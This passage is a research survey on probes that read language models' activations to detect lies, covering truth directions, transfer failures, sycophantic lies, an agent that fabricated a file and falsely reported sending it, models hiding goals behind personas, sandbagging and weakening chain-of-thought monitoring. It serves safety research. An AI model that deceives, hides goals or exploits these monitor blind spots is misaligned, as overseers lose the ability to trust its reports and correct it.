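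Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained failures on statements containing "not" in a similar way. They found that truth occupies a plane in the activations instead of a line. One direction in it, *g*, points from false to true for every statement. Another, *p*, points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones. Plain statements therefore separate along *g* + *p*, and negated ones along *g* − *p*. If *g* and *p* are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is

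(|*g*|² − |*p*|²) / (|*g*|² + |*p*|²)

When *g* and *p* are equally long, this is zero, so a probe fitted on plain statements does no better than chance on negated ones. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels *p* and leaves *g*.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea, fitted it on simple statements, and tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model lies in conversation. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier detected the lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. A reader asked whether *g* was a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several features that might not occur together in other material. Bürger could not rule out a mixture and said that many more kinds of material needed testing.

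The plane may appear only at one stage of the model's processing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured both components at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In early layers *p* dominated, and probes fitted on plain statements about cities mislabeled nearly all the negated versions. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two components were about equal. In later layers *g* dominated, and the probes also worked on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in Llama-2-13B, where the truth directions for plain and negated statements were opposite at first, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

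The same study also changed the subject while keeping the difficulty low. A probe fitted on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. This rose to 1.0 when the prompt first asked the model whether the statement was correct. But for simple facts, the direction of a probe fitted with that question was almost at right angles to the direction of one fitted without it, so developers would have to keep the prompt the same across subjects.

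### Can developers avoid the problem by fitting without labels?

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so if it worked in the superhuman subject itself, developers would not need a shared direction. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that its formula cannot single out knowledge. Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions a fruit. Let a probe report *h* for the "Yes" version of each question and 1 − *h* for the "No" version. Its loss is

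(*h* + (1 − *h*) − 1)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

so a fruit detector satisfies the formula perfectly. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

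Another experiment is closer to the case of an uneven system. Farquhar and colleagues had a model classify texts by topic, with a prompt containing examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. They ran contrast-consistent search 50 times with different random starting points. Almost half of the resulting probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on the other thirteen topics, so a developer who could check only those thirteen would not have seen the error.

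These results also bear on Collin Burns's hope that a model has only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and then tell apart with a few facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They admit that their probes may have detected only whether the same word appeared twice in the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the right information was there, but finding it required labels.

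### Error detectors that stay within their own task

The strongest evidence against a shared direction comes from probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) fitted such probes on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews, using four models of seven or eight billion parameters. The probes worked well on the task they were fitted on. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, the AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics.

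Across tasks, the probes usually predicted the model's errors only about as well as its output probabilities alone did, though most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, which looks like some transfer. The probes did better only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues also used either the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever was higher, so a perfectly reversed probe counted as a success. This is reasonable for finding out whether two tasks share information, but it overstates how useful the probe would be to someone without labels.

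Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, measured the angles between probes fitted on seven datasets, covering general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, in three models of up to eight billion parameters. Probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine above 0.7, and each worked on the other set. Most other pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which the researchers call near-orthogonal. The term is loose, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, which keeps half of the gap between true and false. The cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy probes lost on a new task.

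Their other tests are more convincing. A probe fitted on six of the tasks did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh. The best weighted combination of the six separate directions also did clearly worse, which means that part of the seventh direction could not be built from the other six. A network that could choose among sixteen small probes did no better.

Stricter cut-offs did not make the probes reliable either. On a task they had not been fitted on, the ordinary probes accepted 34% of the model's wrong answers and 52% of its right ones. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones.

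These results are weaker evidence against truth probes than the paper's title suggests. An error detector should flag a wrong answer that the model believes, but a truth probe should not. Errors also have different causes in different tasks. A model may get a trivia question wrong because it has no memory of the fact, and a sum wrong because it made a mistake in one step. The signs of these two kinds of error could easily lie in different directions even if the model represents belief the same way in both tasks. The datasets also differ in format, length and difficulty, so a probe may fail to transfer for reasons other than the change of subject.

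### A spectrum of directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*) and claims about ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on any one type scored above 0.95 on that type and also worked well on the other four.

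The probes failed when the model said what a user wanted to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions to establish its own answers, then asked again, adding that the user had, say, a doctorate in mathematics and favoured a particular option. They counted a switch to the user's option as a sycophantic lie. Probes fitted on the ordinary statements detected these lies with an AUROC of about 0.55. The probes could handle ordinary science, but here the model was giving in to someone who claimed expertise. An automated researcher reporting to human experts would often be in that position.

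A probe fitted on all the domains together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that fitting on one domain usually fails to find it. They think general directions exist alongside others that work in only one domain or a few, which would explain why some researchers have found good transfer and others have found none. But the joint probe was fitted using labels from every domain in the test. For a superhuman subject, developers would have to find the general direction without such labels.

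Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary angle is a poor guide to transfer. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably in fewer than 100 of them, and differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions hardly affect their scores. They therefore weight each dimension by how much the test activations vary along it. For two probes *a* and *b*, the adjusted cosine is

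*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much they vary in each dimension and together.

A case with two dimensions shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one probe has weights (1, 3) and another (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between them, the adjusted cosine is

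(100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) ≈ 0.998

and the two probes give almost identical scores. In Ying and colleagues' experiments the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

This weakens arguments that rest on ordinary angles alone. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions fitted on school science, biology and common misconceptions in five models of up to eight billion parameters, and no pair has a cosine above 0.31. These directions may be as separate as they look, or they may differ mostly in dimensions that hardly matter. But developers can't use the adjusted cosine to predict whether a probe will work in a subject where a model is superhuman, because calculating it requires a second probe fitted in that subject, and hence labels.

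The general direction may not count as a belief. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, one method must be able to read a belief across subjects, and the model must use that belief. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along directions specific to one domain, the model usually became slightly better at preferring correct answers to factual questions. Pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction could be a blend of specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. The test covered only factual questions, so it may have favoured the specific directions.

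### Different kinds of lie

Sycophancy shows that a probe can fail even when the subject stays the same. Researchers trying to detect deception have studied such failures more closely. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and others, as containing honest and deceptive responses from AI assistants in six scenarios. The deceptive responses include misrepresentation, strategic omission, and evasion through irrelevant truths.

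A truth probe could flag a misrepresentation because it contains a false statement, but an omission or an evasion may mislead the listener using only true statements. If a system truthfully reports that a program passed every test but leaves out a security flaw it noticed, a perfect truth probe would give each sentence a high score. A truth probe could therefore work in every subject and still miss this kind of deception, unless someone ran it on the statement "this program has no security flaws".

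Natarajan and colleagues trained probes to detect the intention to deceive. They gave a model the same fact under two prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other to deceive, and fitted a probe to tell the activations apart. Across 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts, which covered different domains and sentence structures, explained only 2.5%. This suggests that subject matter is a minor problem for these probes, but the design favours that result because it leaves out the end of each sentence, where the fact usually becomes clear.

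The kind of deception mattered much more. On ten datasets, some of them from Liars' Bench, a probe with generic prompts averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set of probes that each targeted one type of deception raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made these choices after seeing the results. Probes fitted on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The generic probe scored 0.984 on one Liars' Bench scenario, in which the model was told to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which models were pressured to deny known facts.

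In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on lies about geography in a 1.5-billion-parameter model perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history (AUROC 1.0), and the other combinations of subjects worked equally well. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned the template. A fairer test would change the format along with the subject.

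For plain statements of similar difficulty, the evidence up to late 2026 suggests that many subjects share a direction, at least in the larger open models. Probes have transferred less well when the model was doing something different with a statement than when the subject changed. These results are more encouraging for uneven systems than the titles of the negative papers suggest, but the experiments covered ordinary areas of human knowledge. None of them shows that the shared direction extends to a subject in which the model has surpassed the people it learned from.

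### More data, larger models and more layers

The obvious remedy is to fit the probe on more varied material. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this on the largest scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A probe fitted only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored 82% on that dataset and 54% on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. They then fitted probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, whose task types did not appear in the 41. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% from asking the model directly whether each answer was correct.

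The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This is encouraging for developers, who could collect ten reliable labels in many subjects, including some difficult ones. It may also explain part of the disagreement with Azizian and colleagues, whose mixtures contained only six tasks. But 70% is still far from dependable, and it is unclear whether a hundred more datasets would raise it to 90% or only to 72%.

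Larger models have helped in some tests. Marks and Tegmark's probes carried over better in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 than in the smallest one. Liu and colleagues reached 74% with a 13-billion-parameter model and 70% with its 7-billion relative, but 77% with Mistral-7B, so size was not the only factor. Larger size also did not solve the problem of detecting sycophantic lies. In Ying and colleagues' 70-billion model, a probe fitted on four of their types of statement scored 0.74 on these lies before the developer trained the model as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. In the 8-billion model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Further training can thus move the directions for different types of statement apart, and developers can't assume that a probe that works on one version of a model will work on the next.

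One reason to combine layers is that different subjects become readable at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth of simple facts was readable in early to middle layers, and the truth of sums only later. Liu and colleagues combined readings from selected places across the layers and found that one or two places per dataset usually worked best. Azizian and colleagues cite an earlier method by Beigi and others that used every layer and still did significantly worse on unfamiliar data. Combining layers may help, but nobody has shown that it solves the problem.

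Another remedy is to discard the parts of the activations specific to the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when the model concealed the trade in a report, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then split the activations into 100 components and searched for the few that transferred best. Using 8 to 15 of these on average, a probe still fitted only on role-play did almost as well as one fitted on the new data, so the role-play examples did contain a direction that worked elsewhere.

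But the search used labels from the new datasets. To replace those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, and judge whether the component captured deception in general or something specific to role-play. Keeping the components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap to the labelled search on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data. A superhuman subject might differ even more from the training data, and the judge would have to understand the subject to tell which components were general.

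Developers can estimate the risk by leaving out whole subjects. They would fit a probe on all but one of the subjects they can check, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each. Suppose that it succeeds on all 20 of 20 subjects. If it actually failed in 14% of subjects, a run like that would still occur about one time in twenty, since

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

so even a perfect record leaves room for a failure rate of about one subject in seven. The estimate also assumes that the superhuman subject resembles a random choice from the same collection.

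A probe fitted in other subjects may not work on discoveries that only the model has made. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed that a shared truth direction comes from true statements appearing together in human writing. If they are right, the text would not have taught the model to connect its own discoveries with other truths, because nobody has written about them. The model might still connect them, because one general notion of truth is simpler than many separate ones. Developers could look for evidence by fitting a probe entirely on other subjects and then testing it on chess positions or proof steps that human experts misjudge.

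## Is an imperfect probe good enough for the first generation?

The bootstrapping argument requires only a probe whose errors are rare or harmless enough for people to rely on the first transformative systems, even if it doesn't work in every subject. Researchers have measured those errors mainly in experiments on lying, in which a model says something that it represents as false.

### Measured error rates

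In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, trained a linear probe to detect deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. They set the alarm threshold aiming for false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, the probe caught 96% of the lies in a role-playing test.

When Cooney repeated the work, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. The published code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although a response's score is the average over its tokens. Correcting this lowered the catch rate, so the original threshold must have been too low, giving a false alarm rate above 1%. Another reproduction, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), caught 86.7%. Nearly identical probes thus missed 4%, 13% or 27% of lies.

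Tests on ordinary chat may also understate how often a probe raises false alarms in technical work. A probe could flag an honest report of a failed experiment or a security hole as deceptive more often than it flags a recipe.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good catch rate at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks and put pressure on them as they worked. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created its own file under the original name and told the user it had sent the printable label.

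A probe for false reports of this kind had an AUROC of 0.979. When Zhang and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at a 2% false-alarm rate and all 37 at 5%. The lies scored higher than nearly all the neutral turns, but most scored lower than the top 1%.

Even 1% adds up when an agent works in many steps. The runs averaged 16 turns, and if false alarms are independent, an honest run of that length has a

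1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

chance of triggering at least one. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from Gemini agents. It could detect what GLM made of the record, but not what Gemini believed.

The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. In many, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. The team tested the resulting probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a side task. After each step, they asked the agent, for example, whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes".

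The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios and 0.980 on another. The best language models monitoring the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than one of these monitors, and it cost much less to run. Probes also worked better on larger models and kept improving with more training data.

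Hollinsworth and colleagues chose each threshold on the same episodes they used for testing, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in use than in their tests. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic deployments.

They also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, a setting in which Cooney's detectors had done poorly. The new probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one trained to do badly at mathematics. But asking the models whether they had responded truthfully, and using their output probabilities as the score, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes.

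One of these models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider only when its instructions said the customer was on the enterprise plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, with a 2% false alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no such goal. A developer who interviewed only that persona would have found nothing wrong.

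As Karnofsky feared, a probe can lose reliability when developers use it as a training signal. Ordinary reward training can also break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result in which probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 outside their own domain, worse than guessing, after training that never targeted them. In its own experiments, probes fitted only on contexts where the model did as asked scored near zero, while probes fitted on a mixture that included deceptive contexts scored 1.0. The information was still there, but the first probes' scores were reversed. Developers therefore need to retest probes after each round of training, using examples of the model lying.

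### How do researchers know that a model is lying?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say such examples are hard to find. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo Research study. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a response as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

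Some misleading behaviour involves no strategy. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to a user called Alice may only be responding to the name. If so, a probe that detects real attempts to deceive should not flag the model, but a test could count the absence of a flag as a miss.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro begins its answer with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", then denies the breach. Under MASK's scoring, the denial would count as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

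A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided some of these problems by looking for statements that the model knows are false, whatever its intentions. They built their training data mainly from statements that contradict a widely known fact or something earlier in the same transcript. These labels are reliable because anyone can check them, but that also makes them the cases where people least need a probe. The tests on hidden goals go further, because the transcript alone can't show whether a denial is true. Researchers have to judge it from what they trained each model to do.

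Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning, which may include an explicit plan to lie, but this works only for lies that appear in the reasoning. Cooney describes the difficulty as circular, because researchers can't prove that a test model is lying without some other way of detecting the lie. Their tests therefore contain only lies that at least one method can detect, which may leave out the most dangerous ones.

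The same uncertainty applies to developers' reports on their own models. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often complies when instructed to assert things it knows to be false. The first finding is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught strategic deception, and nobody has a set of confirmed cases to test that on.

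### A million claims a day

An automated researcher would work so fast that even small error rates would produce many errors. Suppose a system makes a million claims a day, 1% of which it knows to be false. A probe catches 95% of these and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. Now suppose a tenth of the claims, including a tenth of the false ones, lie in a superhuman domain where the probe catches only 60% of the false ones. The table compares the two cases.

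| | Probe works equally well everywhere | A tenth of claims in a superhuman domain |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the system knows are false | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 9,500 | 9,150 |
| Missed | 500 | 850 |
| Missed where no person can check | 0 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,900 |

More than half of the 19,400 alarms in the first case are false. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 400 people working eight-hour days. A slower second monitor could sort the alarms first. If it confirmed 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 8,550 real alarms and 495 false ones, but the number of missed falsehoods would rise from 500 to 1,450.

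In the second case, the probe's true catch rate is 91.5%, but tests on checkable claims would still show 95%, so developers would have no sign that anything was wrong. The alarms in the superhuman domain would also be of limited use, because 990 of the 1,590 would be false and no person could tell which.

The 95% figure is optimistic compared with some measured rates. A probe that caught 18.9% of falsehoods with a 1% false alarm rate, as in *AgentDecept*, would miss 8,110 of the 10,000. Lowering the threshold enough to catch every falsehood, with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce 49,500 false alarms, or about five out of every six alarms.

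Counting claims also treats them as equally important. Most of the missed falsehoods might be trivial, such as the system saying it read a file it only skimmed, but a single false statement that a new training method is safe could matter more than all the others.

### A probe as an early warning

A probe can be useful without catching every lie. Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes that "basic mind-reading" would give developers early warning of a problem, or early evidence that there was none, so that they could adjust how cautious they were. For this, they only need to notice that a system lies.

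Even a weak probe can do this if the system lies often. If it catches each lie with a probability of 18.9%, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of twenty is

1 − 0.811²⁰ ≈ 98%

The number of alarms can be a warning by itself. In the example above, an honest system would trigger about 10,000 alarms a day and the lying one triggers 19,400, a difference developers would see without checking any claims.

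Rare lies are much harder to notice. A system that told 100 lies a day would trigger about 10,094 alarms, only about 94 more than an honest system. An honest system's count would typically vary by about 100 from day to day, so the difference could easily be chance. If a new kind of work raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, that would add 1,000 alarms.

A probe's misses may also not be independent. Twenty interviews with the free-user persona would have been no more informative than one, because the probe failed for the same reason each time. Similarly, a probe that fails in one subject will keep failing in that subject.

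Cooney's "weak hope" for lie detectors is that they will be one useful auditing tool among many. The "strong hope" is that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. In June 2026 Cooney judged the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. The FAR.AI results from October make the weak hope considerably more plausible. They leave the strong one in doubt, because a denial that is sincere in one persona is weak evidence about the others.

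FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that monitors which read only a model's text have structural limits, and that methods using its internal representations are more promising. *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI's interpretability team, found that asking a model directly and probing its activations worked better in combination than either did alone. But the simpler methods of fine-tuning and prompting beat probes on a 2025 Anthropic benchmark, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, though no method looked like a real success.

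Premise 3 of the bootstrapping argument is about systems that people have kept honest, whereas an early warning alerts developers to a system that is not honest. They then have to pause its work, find out what went wrong and fix it, and a developer racing against competitors may be unwilling to stop.

### Research that experiments can check

Probes matter less if errors show up in the research itself. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. He expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of this work. Much of it could improve the tools for judging research that experiments can't settle, including methods for reading a model's internals.

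*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, 2026) offers evidence for this. Teams of five Claude agents tried to reduce ten failures, such as sycophancy and deception, one at a time. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on several benchmarks. The agents repeated this process for up to two days.

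For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every failure, in open-ended audits, where another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. They did not carry over when the agents had worked on only one benchmark, so the result depended on people supplying a varied set of benchmarks.

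The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers proposed ideas for. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents did no better or worse when they started from a human idea.

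These gains held up better than those from Anthropic's earlier experiment with a weak teacher and a strong student. The Decoder reported that the earlier gains disappeared in production. The contrast suggests that developers should test automated research on several benchmarks and at a larger scale before relying on it.

None of this required a truth probe. If a trained model does better on a hidden test, we can trust that improvement even if the agent that trained it was dishonest, provided that the agent could not tamper with the test. The weak point is the choice of test. Chen and colleagues cite MASK as an example of how public benchmarks make deception measurable, but Smith and colleagues doubt its labels. A method that raised a model's MASK score might make the model more honest, or only less willing to play a secret agent.

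### Mistakes that the system believes

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider deciding what a test score means one of the hardest tasks to automate. They argue that research done by AI agents could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system even if all the agents were trying to help.

They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research produces an overall assessment of how likely the next system is to be scheming, and that assessment depends on two of these harder fuzzy tasks.

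The first is to judge from the available evidence whether a system is aligned. Developers can't safely test this by giving the system a chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect measures. Bowkis and colleagues include honesty tests and probes among these. A probe result is therefore an input to the fuzzy judgement and can't replace it.

The second is to combine evidence that shares the same weaknesses. Suppose that three studies all find a system safe, and that each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all three mislead with a probability of

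0.1³ = 0.1%

But if they all use the same probe, and the risk comes entirely from a fault in that probe, the probability is 10%. A developer who multiplied the three figures would underestimate it by a factor of 100, even if each study's figure were correct.

Using AIs as researchers could make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the system that it is being tested. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

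Scientists in other fields can recover from bad judgements. Physicists accepted for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because acting on a wrong assessment could mean deploying a dangerous system.

A truth probe would not help with errors the system sincerely believes, and such errors may be common. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, says of models that overrate their own work, "That's what it actually thinks for that moment."

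But a probe could help when a model detects a problem and doesn't report it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out issues in their own work, because doing so would lose them reward. A reviewer could run the probe on the statement "this experiment has a serious flaw" for every report. This could help catch errors the model has detected, though it wouldn't solve the problem of fuzzy tasks.

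Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining approaches and consider both unsolved. Developers can train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that good judgement generalises, or they can break hard judgements into easier parts that people can supervise. Carlsmith would reply that automated experiments can improve these methods. This is plausible for the easier parts, many of which have checkable answers, but someone still has to judge whether the improved method is good enough for the final assessment.

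### When written reasoning becomes less reliable

Developers have relied heavily on another imperfect method, reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, described this method as imperfect but promising.

By September 2026, Pachocki had written that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the supervision puts pressure on the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing any reasoning.

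He hopes to slow this decline, and sees great value in monitoring activations as well as written reasoning, not instead of it, for instance by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals. Even so, he expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

As models' written reasoning reveals less, developers would have to rely more on probes. If reading the reasoning misses 20% of lies, a probe misses 5%, and the misses are independent, the two together miss 1%. If reading the reasoning instead misses 60%, the two together miss 3%, even though the probe is as good as before. Written reasoning is also one of the main sources of labels for testing probes, so when models stop writing down that they intend to lie, researchers lose their clearest examples of lying.

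### The condition for each subject

The error rates and the example of a million claims suggest a way to restate the bootstrapping argument without the term "human-level". In place of its first two premises, it would need one condition:

*For each subject in which people rely on the system's reports, either people can check those reports or developers have validated the probe in that subject.*

The condition concerns the system's reports, so its average ability doesn't matter. A system could be far better than any person at proving theorems and still meet the condition in mathematics, because a proof checker can check its reports. A system of modest overall ability would fail the condition in computer security if people relied on its claim that a program was safe but could neither check that claim nor test the probe on similar ones.

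To validate a probe, developers need statements from the subject itself, with answers from a source better than the people the system surpasses, and they have to know which of these statements the system is lying about. If a probe catches all of 59 known lies, they can be fairly sure that it misses fewer than 5% in that subject, since a probe that missed 5% would pass with a probability of only

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

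To show by the same standard that the false alarm rate is below 1%, they would need to run the probe on 299 honest statements without a false alarm. They would have to repeat both tests for every persona the system might adopt and after every round of training.

How much of alignment research meets the condition? The table gives a rough answer for its main parts.

| Part of the work | Can people check the reports? | Can developers validate a probe? |
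|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Mostly, by reading the code and repeating the runs | Yes, with planted bugs and altered results |
| Reducing a measured failure | Yes, on hidden tests | Yes, with the same tests |
| Looking for security flaws | Yes when the system reports a flaw, often not when it reports none | Partly, with planted flaws |
| Predicting which experiments will work | Only afterwards | Yes, once the results are in |
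| Deciding whether a test measures what matters | Poorly | Hardly, because experts disagree about the answers |
| Combining the evidence into a safety assessment | Poorly | Hardly, because nobody can safely find out the answer |

The first two parts already take up much of an alignment researcher's day, and AI agents are good at them. An imperfect probe is probably good enough for these parts, because someone who repeats the experiment will often discover a missed lie. Developers could meet the condition for security flaws and predictions with planned effort, such as planting flaws that experts overlook.

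The last two parts meet neither half of the condition, and the others feed into them. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own, and no consensus on what one should require.

People could make these judgements themselves. If this takes a tenth of researchers' time, the whole effort can speed up at most tenfold, by the same arithmetic behind Leike's target of 99%. They would also have to read much more evidence than any research group produces today, nearly all of it written by the system whose successor they are assessing.
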